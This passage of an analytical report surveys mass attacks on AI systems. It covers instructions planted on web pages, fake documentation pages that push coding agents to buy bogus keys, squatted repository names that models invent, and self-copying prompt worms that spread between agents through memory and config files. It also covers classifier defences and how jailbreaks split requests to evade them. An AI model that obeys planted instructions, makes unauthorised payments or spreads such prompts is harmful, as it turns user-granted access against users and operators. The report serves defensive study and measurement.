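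Chatbot deployments are also more alike than they need to be. Most of the plugin customers Kaya and colleagues studied had kept a default system prompt, so an attacker had little to learn about each one. Where deployments do differ, the attacker can use a model to adapt the attack. The obstacle Herley described still protects a chatbot if that adaptation takes human work, but much less if software can do it for a few cents.

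## Instructions planted on web pages for any AI system that reads them

In a broadcast injection, an attacker publishes instructions on a web page once, and every AI system that reads the page becomes a target. Each additional target takes almost no extra work because search assistants, coding agents and other AI systems fetch web pages in the course of their work, whereas a script that attacks 20,000 chatbots has to message each one. A page on the open web can reach systems from any company, while a malicious customer review reaches only the chatbot of the shop that displays it.

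An attacker who plants instructions on a web page cannot choose which systems read it, does not know what tools those systems have, and rarely learns why an attempt failed. In the break-even formula, the delivery cost *c* falls to nearly zero, but *p*, the chance of success on one target, becomes the product of several probabilities.

### The steps between publication and gain

Publishing the instructions is the easiest step, since anyone can set up a website. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for planted instructions. Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions they found on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions.

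Many planted instructions never reach a model. An AI system first has to open that particular page out of billions, so some attackers also try to push their pages up the search results. The system's software then has to pass the planted text on to the model. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of the instructions in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code. Human visitors won't notice them, but software that extracts only the visible text will drop them.

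A model that receives planted instructions usually ignores them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the instructions up to 8% of the time. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

A model that follows a planted instruction still needs the means to carry it out. An assistant that can only summarise pages cannot send money, and operators can limit spending or require a person's approval. Even if the money is sent, the attacker may not keep it, because a payment company may reverse the transfer.

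In an example with invented figures, AI systems visit a page 100,000 times. The planted text reaches the model on half of those visits, the model follows the instructions 1% of the time, and 2% of the systems that follow them can make a payment. The attacker receives ten payments of $3 each, which may not cover the cost of the website. If the text asks only for a favourable mention, the systems don't need a payment tool, so the same visits produce 500 biased answers. This difference shows why planted advertising can be profitable even when planted theft is not.

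The visits are also not independent. If one popular assistant makes most of them, the planted text will probably work on many visits or on hardly any, as with a text sent to chatbots that share a weakness.

### Google's scan and the absolute numbers

Counting planted texts measures only the first of these steps. It doesn't show whether an AI system read any of the texts or whether anyone was harmed.

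Google published the results of such a search in April 2026. It also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each but miss most social media because they leave out sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google first looked for phrases typical of prompt injections. Most of the matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Google then had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious text fit the page's subject, and finally had people review the results.

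Google sorted most of what remained into six categories:

- harmless pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone
- guidance meant to improve AI summaries of the page
- attempts to get a business recommended over its competitors
- attempts to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy data, for example by having an agent delete the user's files

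Only the last two categories are malicious. Google found only a small number of attempts at theft, and they were less sophisticated than the rest. It found no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. The destructive texts were simple and, in Google's view, unlikely to work. Most of the writers seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

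Google then repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Snapshots also differ in size, so a raw count could grow by half just because the later snapshot had three billion pages instead of two. Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) notes that three months are too short for a historical series. Google expects further growth because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to lower their costs.

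Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 telltale phrases and found 27,860 matches. After manual checks, 12,075 planted instructions remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The true numbers are probably higher, since the search could not find instructions in unusual wording.

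The researchers added cases from two catalogues of internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The table shows the apparent purposes of these instructions, some of which are counted under more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly with demands for meaningless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
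| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempted thefts targeted only the system prompt. Many of the other instructions come from a conflict between website owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages, so the total is not a count of criminal attacks. Some instructions are protective. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its article on planted instructions by asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

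### Forcepoint's ten payloads

In the same week as Google, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples of such instructions from live websites in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two were meant to obtain money, one through a $5,000 PayPal payment and the other through a donation link. One was a request for a secret access key, one contained a command to delete files, and one was meant to send an agent to a website's administration page. Three were intended to change what an assistant tells its user, for example by having it promote the site author's consulting work. The other two were intended to make the assistant refuse to discuss the page.

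Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls several of the payloads fairly innocuous. The text that advertised consulting work also included an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through the summary. The request for a secret key mentions a "flag", which players look for in hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle. The evidence consists of text on web pages and includes no agent that acted on it, although Sewani writes that every case follows a chain ending in a real-world action.

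Sewani also infers from templates shared across several domains that the people writing the instructions use "organized tooling" and are not experimenting separately. Reuse is also common in the larger collection, where Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 instructions into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the cases. But reuse has several causes. One template appears 1,463 times on only two hosts, probably because a few site owners or contributors repeated it. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, about once on each, which suggests a common source, perhaps a single operator or a piece of software. That template, though, only asks the model to repeat a fixed text endlessly, which brings its author no money.

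Different domains can also have the same owner. Unit 42 found the $5,000 PayPal instruction from Forcepoint's list on two sites with similar names, and both sites pointed to the same PayPal account. The two companies report some of the same pages, so adding their examples together would count some pages twice.

The clearest case of fraud that Unit 42 describes is a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Its author relied less on chance visits, because ad checkers read whatever advertisers submit. Unit 42 calls the case an ad review bypass in a heading, but states in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use.

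Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the reports from Google and Forcepoint in April 2026 and concluded that neither had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Pages that ask agents to pay

The security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website, found by early July 2026, that posed as the documentation of a software library. The site's creator had filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help with the library might find it. In hidden text, the creator told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with a card or cryptocurrency. The key was fake, and human visitors saw the same payment options, so the page could defraud people as well.

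Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website. One of the ten sites, which sold running shoes, was already on Unit 42's list. These links between the sites are better evidence of an organised campaign than shared wording, but ten websites are still a small operation.

To see whether the text worked, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a closed test environment. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test favoured the attacker because the agent had no spending limit and always reached the page. It also gives only a yes or no for each model, so it doesn't show how often a vulnerable model would pay.

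No real money moved in the test, although Zscaler's report describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. The wallet therefore provides no evidence that an agent paid for the fake key, though card payments would not appear there.

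The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, states in a summary labelled as AI-generated that the campaigns caused financial losses. However, Zscaler's own report documents only planted text and obedience in a test, with no victims. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases could therefore count planted instructions as a completed theft.

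The second campaign that Zscaler found used a website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site told AI systems to present it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A search assistant can therefore block this kind of attack by checking a site's identity against an independent source, even if its model would sometimes accept the fake without that check.

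### Injection tools for sale

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents. It drew on the same research by the security company Proofpoint that *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) had covered on 30 July.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* draws on advertisements and discussions in closed criminal forums. Sellers offered four generators, which put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations or web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, so at $3 per payment, a buyer would need about 50 successful payments a month to cover the cheapest one.

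Only the web page generator is designed to reach any AI system that reads its output. Emails and invitations go to chosen recipients, although a sender can choose very many. An invitation can also enter a calendar before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read it without any action by the user. Proofpoint also says that criminals plan to put instructions into online advertisements. This could make AI systems much more likely to retrieve the instructions, since advertisements can appear on popular pages that these systems already visit.

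Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and says an agent might not process the part of one PDF that contained the instruction. The advertisements show that somebody hopes to sell such tools, but not how many people have bought them or whether the tools work against current assistants. Proofpoint also says criminals have moved towards AI targets less than many security managers expected, and suspects that they have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that few AI systems both follow a page's instructions and can spend money.

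### Companies that plant recommendations for themselves

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described companies that hide instructions for AI assistants behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

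Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The tools' makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The common source of the shared wording is therefore marketing software, not a criminal group.

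Each of these buttons needs a person to click it, so they are not pure broadcast injections, but they give the attacker two advantages over hidden text on a page. First, the instruction arrives as a message from the user, which the instruction hierarchy ranks above web content. Second, if the assistant stores the instruction in its memory, it can also affect later, unrelated conversations, so one click might influence a purchase weeks afterwards.

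Other companies put the instruction into the page. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions that promoted content or products and 502 that demanded positive reviews. Google saw one elaborate example that seemed to come from an automated marketing program. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a paper from October 2026, studies this situation in assistants that offer help unprompted. Under its threat model, a provider controls only its own content and cannot see the user's private information. The paper examines whether that is enough to redirect the assistant's choices.

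Microsoft counted links, but not changed memories or lost sales. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business that loses its reserves on a recommended cryptocurrency platform, are hypothetical. Actual harm would be hard to measure even if it were common. A user who receives a biased recommendation has no obvious sign of harm to report, such as an unexplained charge, and to detect the bias would have to know what the assistant would have recommended without the planted text.

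## Attacks that draw agents in or spread from one agent to another

An attacker can easily publish instructions on an obscure web page, but few AI systems will read it. Popular pages have many readers, but changing one usually requires breaking into a secured server. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off and a way around it that uses names models predictably get wrong.

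### Names that models invent

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to download a popular new project from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People tend to remember a project's name but not the account that owns it, so the assistant has to supply the account. If the project is newer than the model's training data, the model often makes up a plausible owner. An attacker can register that name and publish a copy of the project there with planted instructions. Because the real project is popular, many users' requests can lead assistants to the attacker's copy. Typosquatting, the registration of misspelled web addresses, works similarly but relies on mistakes by people.

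The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the addresses of 15 projects, 100 times each. The models named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025. An attacker cannot use all of these errors, because some of the wrong owners are real accounts and others are placeholders. In 27% of the answers about the 2025 projects, the owner was a name that anyone could have registered.

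Different models also make different guesses. By the paper's estimate, one well-chosen name per project would match 9% to 35% of the wrong answers, and five names would match 24% to 84%. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) points out that the victims' computers can run any operating system. Unlike the worms in the older monoculture debate, this attack doesn't need computers with the same software, only models that make the same mistake.

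Personal assistants have a similar problem with skills, which are add-ons that contain instructions and files. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer, gets its skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Each skill there has a display title and a separate identifier. The assistant turned the title into an identifier that did not exist in 127 of 140 requests to install one of 14 skills. The team had picked skills whose names made the error likely, so the rate for an average skill is probably lower.

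### Tests on eleven combinations of assistant and model

To test the whole attack, the researchers registered invented names themselves and ran the payloads (the harmful part of an attack) only on their own test machines. Some payloads ran a script. On coding assistants, the script collected fake credentials and sent them to the researchers' server, and on personal assistants it gave the researchers remote control of the test computer's command line. Other payloads misused the assistant's built-in tools, for example to send the researchers the conversation. Across both kinds of payload, the success rate was 20% to 65% on coding assistants and 40% to 100% on personal assistants. The table shows the results for the script payloads.

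| Assistant and model | Trials | Fetched the attacker's version | Script ran, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 7 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 20 | 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 | 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 20 | 11 | 45% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 | 10 | 40% |
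| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The rates are rough because there were so few trials. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, and ten in ten with any rate above about 69%. All the coding assistants faced the same project, so the results may not hold for other projects. For the personal assistants, the team measured fetching and running in separate tests and multiplied the two rates. Among these assistants, the attack succeeded least often against GPT-5.4 Codex because it was the only model that fully inspected the scripts, and it sometimes refused to run them.

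The paper gives its highest error rate for code projects as 85% in the abstract but 100% in the introduction. The detailed results support the higher figure, because in 53 of the 60 pairings of a new project with a model, the model never named the right owner.

The title refers to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. Spira and colleagues argue that an attacker could assemble one this way, but they did not build one. They did not measure how many people ask an assistant for a new project without naming its owner, so nobody knows how many computers one registered name would reach. They also did not test whether the malware checks at GitHub and ClawHub would have removed a harmful version. They cite other research that found that such checks are easy to bypass and that ClawHub had 824 malicious skills.

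### Countermeasures and the vendors' replies

The most effective countermeasure in the tests was a web search. When Cursor's command-line assistant searched before downloading, it chose the right project 93.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% when it did not search. It skipped the search in about a third of runs, and the rate varied with the model and the wording of the request. Spira and colleagues therefore recommend that developers build the search into the download tool, so that the model cannot skip it. Searching does not help when two projects have confusingly similar names. In one such case, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still chose the wrong project in 55% of runs.

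Platforms could reserve the names that models are most likely to invent and redirect them to the real project. They could also stop other accounts from reusing the name of an existing project, although programmers on GitHub routinely keep copies of each other's projects under the same name. Either measure would protect the users of every assistant, including assistants whose developers do nothing.

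Most vendors replied that the problem lay outside their responsibility. GitHub wrote that registering an available name is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the assistants. Cursor excludes prompt injection from its bug bounty programme. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ruled the report out of scope for the programmes that had received it, and Anthropic and xAI referred the researchers to their model safety contacts. OpenClaw argued that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it, but the user had asked for a different skill. NanoClaw replied that its isolated environment had contained the attack as intended.

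Google opened a bug report without promising a fix, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub went further and is considering reserved names and a mandatory search before installation. It also objected that a registered name alone is not enough for an attack because it screens skills before release, but the study did not test that screening.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A squatted name reaches only agents whose users ask for the right project, but a prompt that makes each victim pass it on can keep reaching new agents without further work by the attacker. A worm is malicious software that copies itself, moves to new machines and does something harmful on each. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes the first worm built for AI assistants, named Morris II after the one that spread across the internet in 1988.

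Their definition of a self-copying prompt is short. Let *G* be a model, *x* the prompt, and *w* and *y* whatever text comes before and after it in the model's input. The prompt copies itself if

*G*(*w*, *x*, *y*) → payload, *x*

The model's output has to contain a copy of the prompt as well as the harmful content, whereas an ordinary injection needs only the harmful content. The copy must also be intact, since a model that summarises or paraphrases the prompt may remove whatever made it work.

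A prompt that a model copies into its output spreads only if the surrounding software sends that output to someone else. Cohen and colleagues tried two routes with an email assistant. In the first, the assistant stores incoming messages and looks up relevant ones when it drafts a reply. A malicious message stays in the store until a later email causes the assistant to retrieve it, and the reply then carries the prompt and private data from the user's mail to the next person. In the second, a prompt hidden in an image influences how the assistant sorts the message, so the software forwards it immediately. Neither route requires the user to click anything, but both require an assistant that processes incoming mail automatically.

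The researchers wrote the email assistant themselves and ran it on virtual machines with their own emails so that no worm could escape. They used models from early 2024, including Gemini Pro and GPT-4. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant.

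### The reproduction number

Whether a worm spreads or dies out depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. For agents it is

*R* = *k* × *p*

where *k* is the number of uninfected agents that an infected one contacts while it remains infected, and *p* is the chance that a contact infects the other agent.

If *p* is the one-in-five rate from the email study and each infected assistant writes to ten others, *R* is 10 × 0.2 = 2. On average, one infection leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round adds 1,024, for a total of 2,047. If each assistant writes to only four others, *R* is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Each round is then on average a fifth smaller than the one before, and the chain dies out after infecting an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 assistants, including the first. The prompt is equally effective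 in both cases, so the difference comes only from the number of contacts. The dividing line is five contacts per assistant, where *R* is 1.

An attacker may still gain from a worm with an *R* below 1. At an *R* of 0.8, an attacker who infects 1,000 assistants directly would end up with about 5,000 in total. Above 1, growth slows as more messages reach assistants that already carry the prompt. This happens early among colleagues who write mostly to each other, so the number of different contacts matters more than the number of messages.

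### A million simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated this kind of growth with up to a million agents. All ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images, and each had its own name and personality. In every round, the program paired the agents at random. One member of each pair picked an image from its memory and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers gave one agent an image whose pixels they had adjusted so that any agent would select it and then behave harmfully. The image infected nearly all the agents within 27 to 31 rounds.

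Agents can also recover, because their memory holds a limited number of images and old ones drop out. Let *β* be the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and *γ* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. If *c* is the infected share of the population, the share in the next round is

(1 − *γ*) × *c* + *β* × *c* × (1 − *c*) / 2

The first term is the infected agents that have not recovered. The second is the new infections, which require an infected questioner and an uninfected partner. The second term is divided by two because only half the agents ask questions in any round.

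The infection dies out if *β* is at most 2*γ*, which is the same as *R* being at most 1. An infected agent asks the question in half of its rounds, so it causes *β*/2 infections per round at first, and it stays infected for 1/*γ* rounds on average. *R* is therefore *β*/(2*γ*). With *β* at 0.8 and *γ* at 0.1, *R* is 4, and the infection settles at 75% of the agents. If *γ* rises to 0.5, *R* falls to 0.8 and the infection disappears, although each contact is just as likely to pass it on. Faster recovery can stop a worm even if the model can't be made more resistant. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets this condition.

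Population size has little effect on how long the attack takes to spread. By their formula, if infection is certain and agents never recover, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. But the simulated agents all ran the same model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks rarely transfer between models, so the result is weak evidence about agents that run on a mixture of models.

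### A worm on unmodified agent software

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a text-based worm on OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw agents can share group chats with people and other agents, and they load their standing instructions from a file each time they start. The worm gets an agent to add its malicious text to this file. From then on, the agent treats the text as its operator's instructions and passes it on to other agents in its group chats.

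The team ran 2,250 trials with five models, three ways of delivering the text and three payloads. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the file, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent passed the worm on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The infected agent could make up to three attempts of up to eight messages each. With Kimi, the success rate rose from 22% after one attempt to 40% after up to three.

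In a further test of 90 chains, the researchers let the worm spread from agent to agent for up to five steps. Chains averaged 4.8 steps when agents recommended an infected skill, 4.1 when they shared a link, and 3.0 when they had to write out the text themselves, because the wording became vaguer with each rewrite. But the two methods that produced longer chains each depend on a single marketplace entry or web page, and removing it would stop new infections through that route everywhere.

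The paper multiplies the success rates from trials by an assumed five contacts and gets reproduction numbers of 4.2 for MiniMax and 2.0 for Kimi. These numbers cover only one cycle of interaction, although an infection can last for many, and they leave out agents that spread the worm without running its payload. Kimi agents passed on the worm in 55% of trials, which would give 2.75 new infections per cycle.

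From these rates, Zhang and colleagues project what would happen to 40,000 agents, about the number of active OpenClaw instances. They assume that operators clean a share *γ* of the infected agents in each cycle. While infections are still rare, their formula multiplies the number of infected agents in each cycle by

(1 + *k* × *p*) × (1 − *γ*)

With five contacts per cycle, the projection ends with 95% to 97% of agents infected if operators clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, and 37% to 58% if they clean half. At the average success rate of 63% and with half the infected agents cleaned, two contacts per cycle initially multiply the number of infected agents by 1.13 each cycle, so the worm persists. With one contact, the factor is 0.82 and the worm dies out. Nobody has measured how many contacts OpenClaw agents actually make per cycle, so the projection cannot show that a real outbreak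 would reach most of them.

The trials ran on one computer with a simulated chat channel. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, since real chats contain other messages, people may notice a strange request, and some operators change the default settings. One optional setting, which discards an agent's changes to its files after each session, reduced the success rate to zero. Blocking risky commands stopped the payloads, but the agents kept infecting others at nearly the same rate. Warnings in the agent's instructions lowered the success rate from 65% to 37% at best. At 37%, an infected agent with five contacts would still infect about 1.85 others per cycle.

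A scanner in Hermes Agent, a separately developed program of the same kind, blocked the worm's original payloads every time. After the researchers adapted the attack by hand, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax, compared with 91% for the similar attack on OpenClaw. Different agent software therefore slows a worm even when the underlying model is the same, but a determined attacker can prepare a version for each program.

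### Demonstrations and incidents

In the Morris II and AgentWorm demonstrations, models actually copied the text, in settings that researchers had built or isolated. The figures of one million agents in *Agent Smith* and 40,000 in the OpenClaw projection come from simulations, whose results depend on assumed patterns of contact. An incident would require agents in ordinary use to infect each other without their owners' consent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm observed on public email systems.

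Published lists don't always separate studies from incidents. The table of attacks in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) includes Morris II and two other entries in the category "AI Worm", but it puts studies and incidents in one column, so the number of entries doesn't show how many attacks had victims.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines how worms spread across different agent platforms. It reports that whether a text can carry a worm depends on where software inserts it into the model's input. It also finds that letting an agent read something can be more dangerous than letting it write, because the agent may obey what it reads. Traditional security models, which protect files from alteration, assume the reverse.

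*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat with a similar name. In that experiment, a model looked for security holes in the computers of an isolated virtual network, broke in and installed a copy of the whole program, which could run on a single graphics processor. The victims did not need to use AI. Break-in attempts often failed, but the worm continued to spread because other copies kept trying the same machines. Scientific American reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the researchers declared such threats "no longer theoretical", and noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Patching the security holes would stop this worm but not a self-copying prompt, which uses only functions that the agent is supposed to have.

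So far, little research covers slow or indirect spread between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent system they deal with and by how quickly the attack takes effect. Only nine of the 144 classifications were for attacks that work across sessions or lie dormant and that involve groups of agents, their marketplaces or their oversight. One person did the sorting, so the exact count is uncertain. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested such delayed attacks, which include worms that wait in an agent's memory or settings until the next session.

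## Detecting repeated attacks and blocking them everywhere

An attacker who sends the same text to 20,000 chatbots gives defenders 20,000 chances to notice it. Suppose somebody notices one attempt in 1,000, perhaps because a filter raises an alarm or a shop owner reads a strange conversation. The chance that 5,000 attempts all go unnoticed is then below 1%. Someone who wants one forbidden answer may never attract attention, but a mass attacker almost certainly will, and so has to make a profit before the defenders react.

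Providers, the companies that run models for other businesses, are in the best position to react. The shop, the bank and the software company from the earlier example all send their users' messages to one provider. Each may receive an attack text only once, but the provider can see the same text arrive through thousands of websites if its customers allow it to compare their messages. Adding the text to a filter in front of the model then protects every deployment at once, including those whose operators have never heard of the attack.

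### Where a central block does not reach

A provider can only block traffic that passes through its own servers. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers, often with a free program called Ollama, don't use those servers. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that the search engine Shodan listed nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, and that another study counted 152,137 over 362 days. The developer of an open model can publish a more robust version, but the owner of each server has to install it. Open weights also let people remove a model's refusals completely, so that they no longer need a jailbreak.

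The provider can still block a known attack text that arrives through an old plugin, but it cannot repair the plugin. Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues found vulnerable to forged conversation histories stayed that way, and their servers send forged histories to the provider in the same form as genuine ones.

An attacker can also spread the attempts across several providers. If four providers each receive 5,000 of 20,000 messages, each has less evidence of the attack. If one provider blocks it, the other three providers' chatbots remain exposed until those providers detect it themselves.

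### Filters on questions and answers

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores a text for signs of forbidden content. An input classifier checks a message before the chatbot answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic protects Claude with Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

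Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past an older pair of such classifiers by splitting a request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or by getting an answer whose meaning was clear only to someone who had seen the question. The researchers therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing power.

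To reduce computation, the team ran a lightweight check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to the classifier, which takes more compute. In the final version, the check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes. The team ran this version silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier.

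Paid testers tried to get all four designs to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious break if it got a design to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
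| Older pair | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version refuses one query in 2,000. Most of these refusals are probably mistakes, because few people ask about weapons. The 3.5 in the table means that it uses 3.5% as much compute as the older pair, not 3.5% of the compute needed to run the model. An earlier paper on these classifiers reported that they added 23% to the compute needed. If the older pair in the table adds about as much, the new system adds less than 1%.

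The reduction in compute use is much better established than the gain in robustness over the two-stage design. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none of their attacks got it to answer all eight questions. They found one serious break in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found only one or two at the two-stage design's rate, so this result is no sign of improvement. Even at the older pair's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The two-stage design also seemed to have no universal jailbreak until experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

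These classifiers detect dangerous knowledge, so they would not stop a visitor from getting a shop's chatbot to grant a discount that only the shop's own rules forbid. To catch this, a provider would need to describe the forbidden behaviour separately for each deployment, or detect attacks by their repetition instead of their content.

Attacks spread over a long conversation are also hard to recognise from their content, since each message may be harmless. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that scored the conversation after every turn. It raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15% of the others. Seeing repeated attacks does not help such a monitor, because additional alarms do not indicate whether an attack is under way.

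Training the protected model to examine the conversation seems to work better. Miah and colleagues' TRACE defence reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attack programs from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the best rival defence reduced it to 31.4%. On test sets of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the model complied 93.3% of the time, so it did not comply with about one in 15. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's one in 2,000, which comes from ordinary traffic.

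### From one observed attack to a filter

Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched widely shared prompts, so for their leaderboard attacks they mostly reused the underlying idea and wrote new text around it. A provider therefore has to block variations it has not yet seen.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to do this from very few examples. Once the provider has found a successful jailbreak, the procedure has three steps:

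- A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes imitations of it for many other harmful requests.
- The provider trains an input classifier on the imitations, together with harmless questions from real users.
- It sets the classifier's threshold so that harmless questions trigger a refusal as often as before.

The researchers tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three models of the time: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They generated 1,000 imitations per strategy. After the classifier had seen one real example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the classifier had never seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

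The imitations accounted for much of this effect. When the team trained the classifier only on copies of the observed examples, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across original and altered strategies. Training it on all the imitations lowered the rate to about 1.3%. The number of imitations mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them. These models ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and using the strongest instead of the weakest lowered the success rate by about 40%.

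Peng and colleagues compared this classifier with four other responses. In one, a language model wrote search patterns for the wording of known attacks. The patterns worked almost as well as the classifier on attacks of the same kind but much worse on altered ones, as expected, since they depend on wording.

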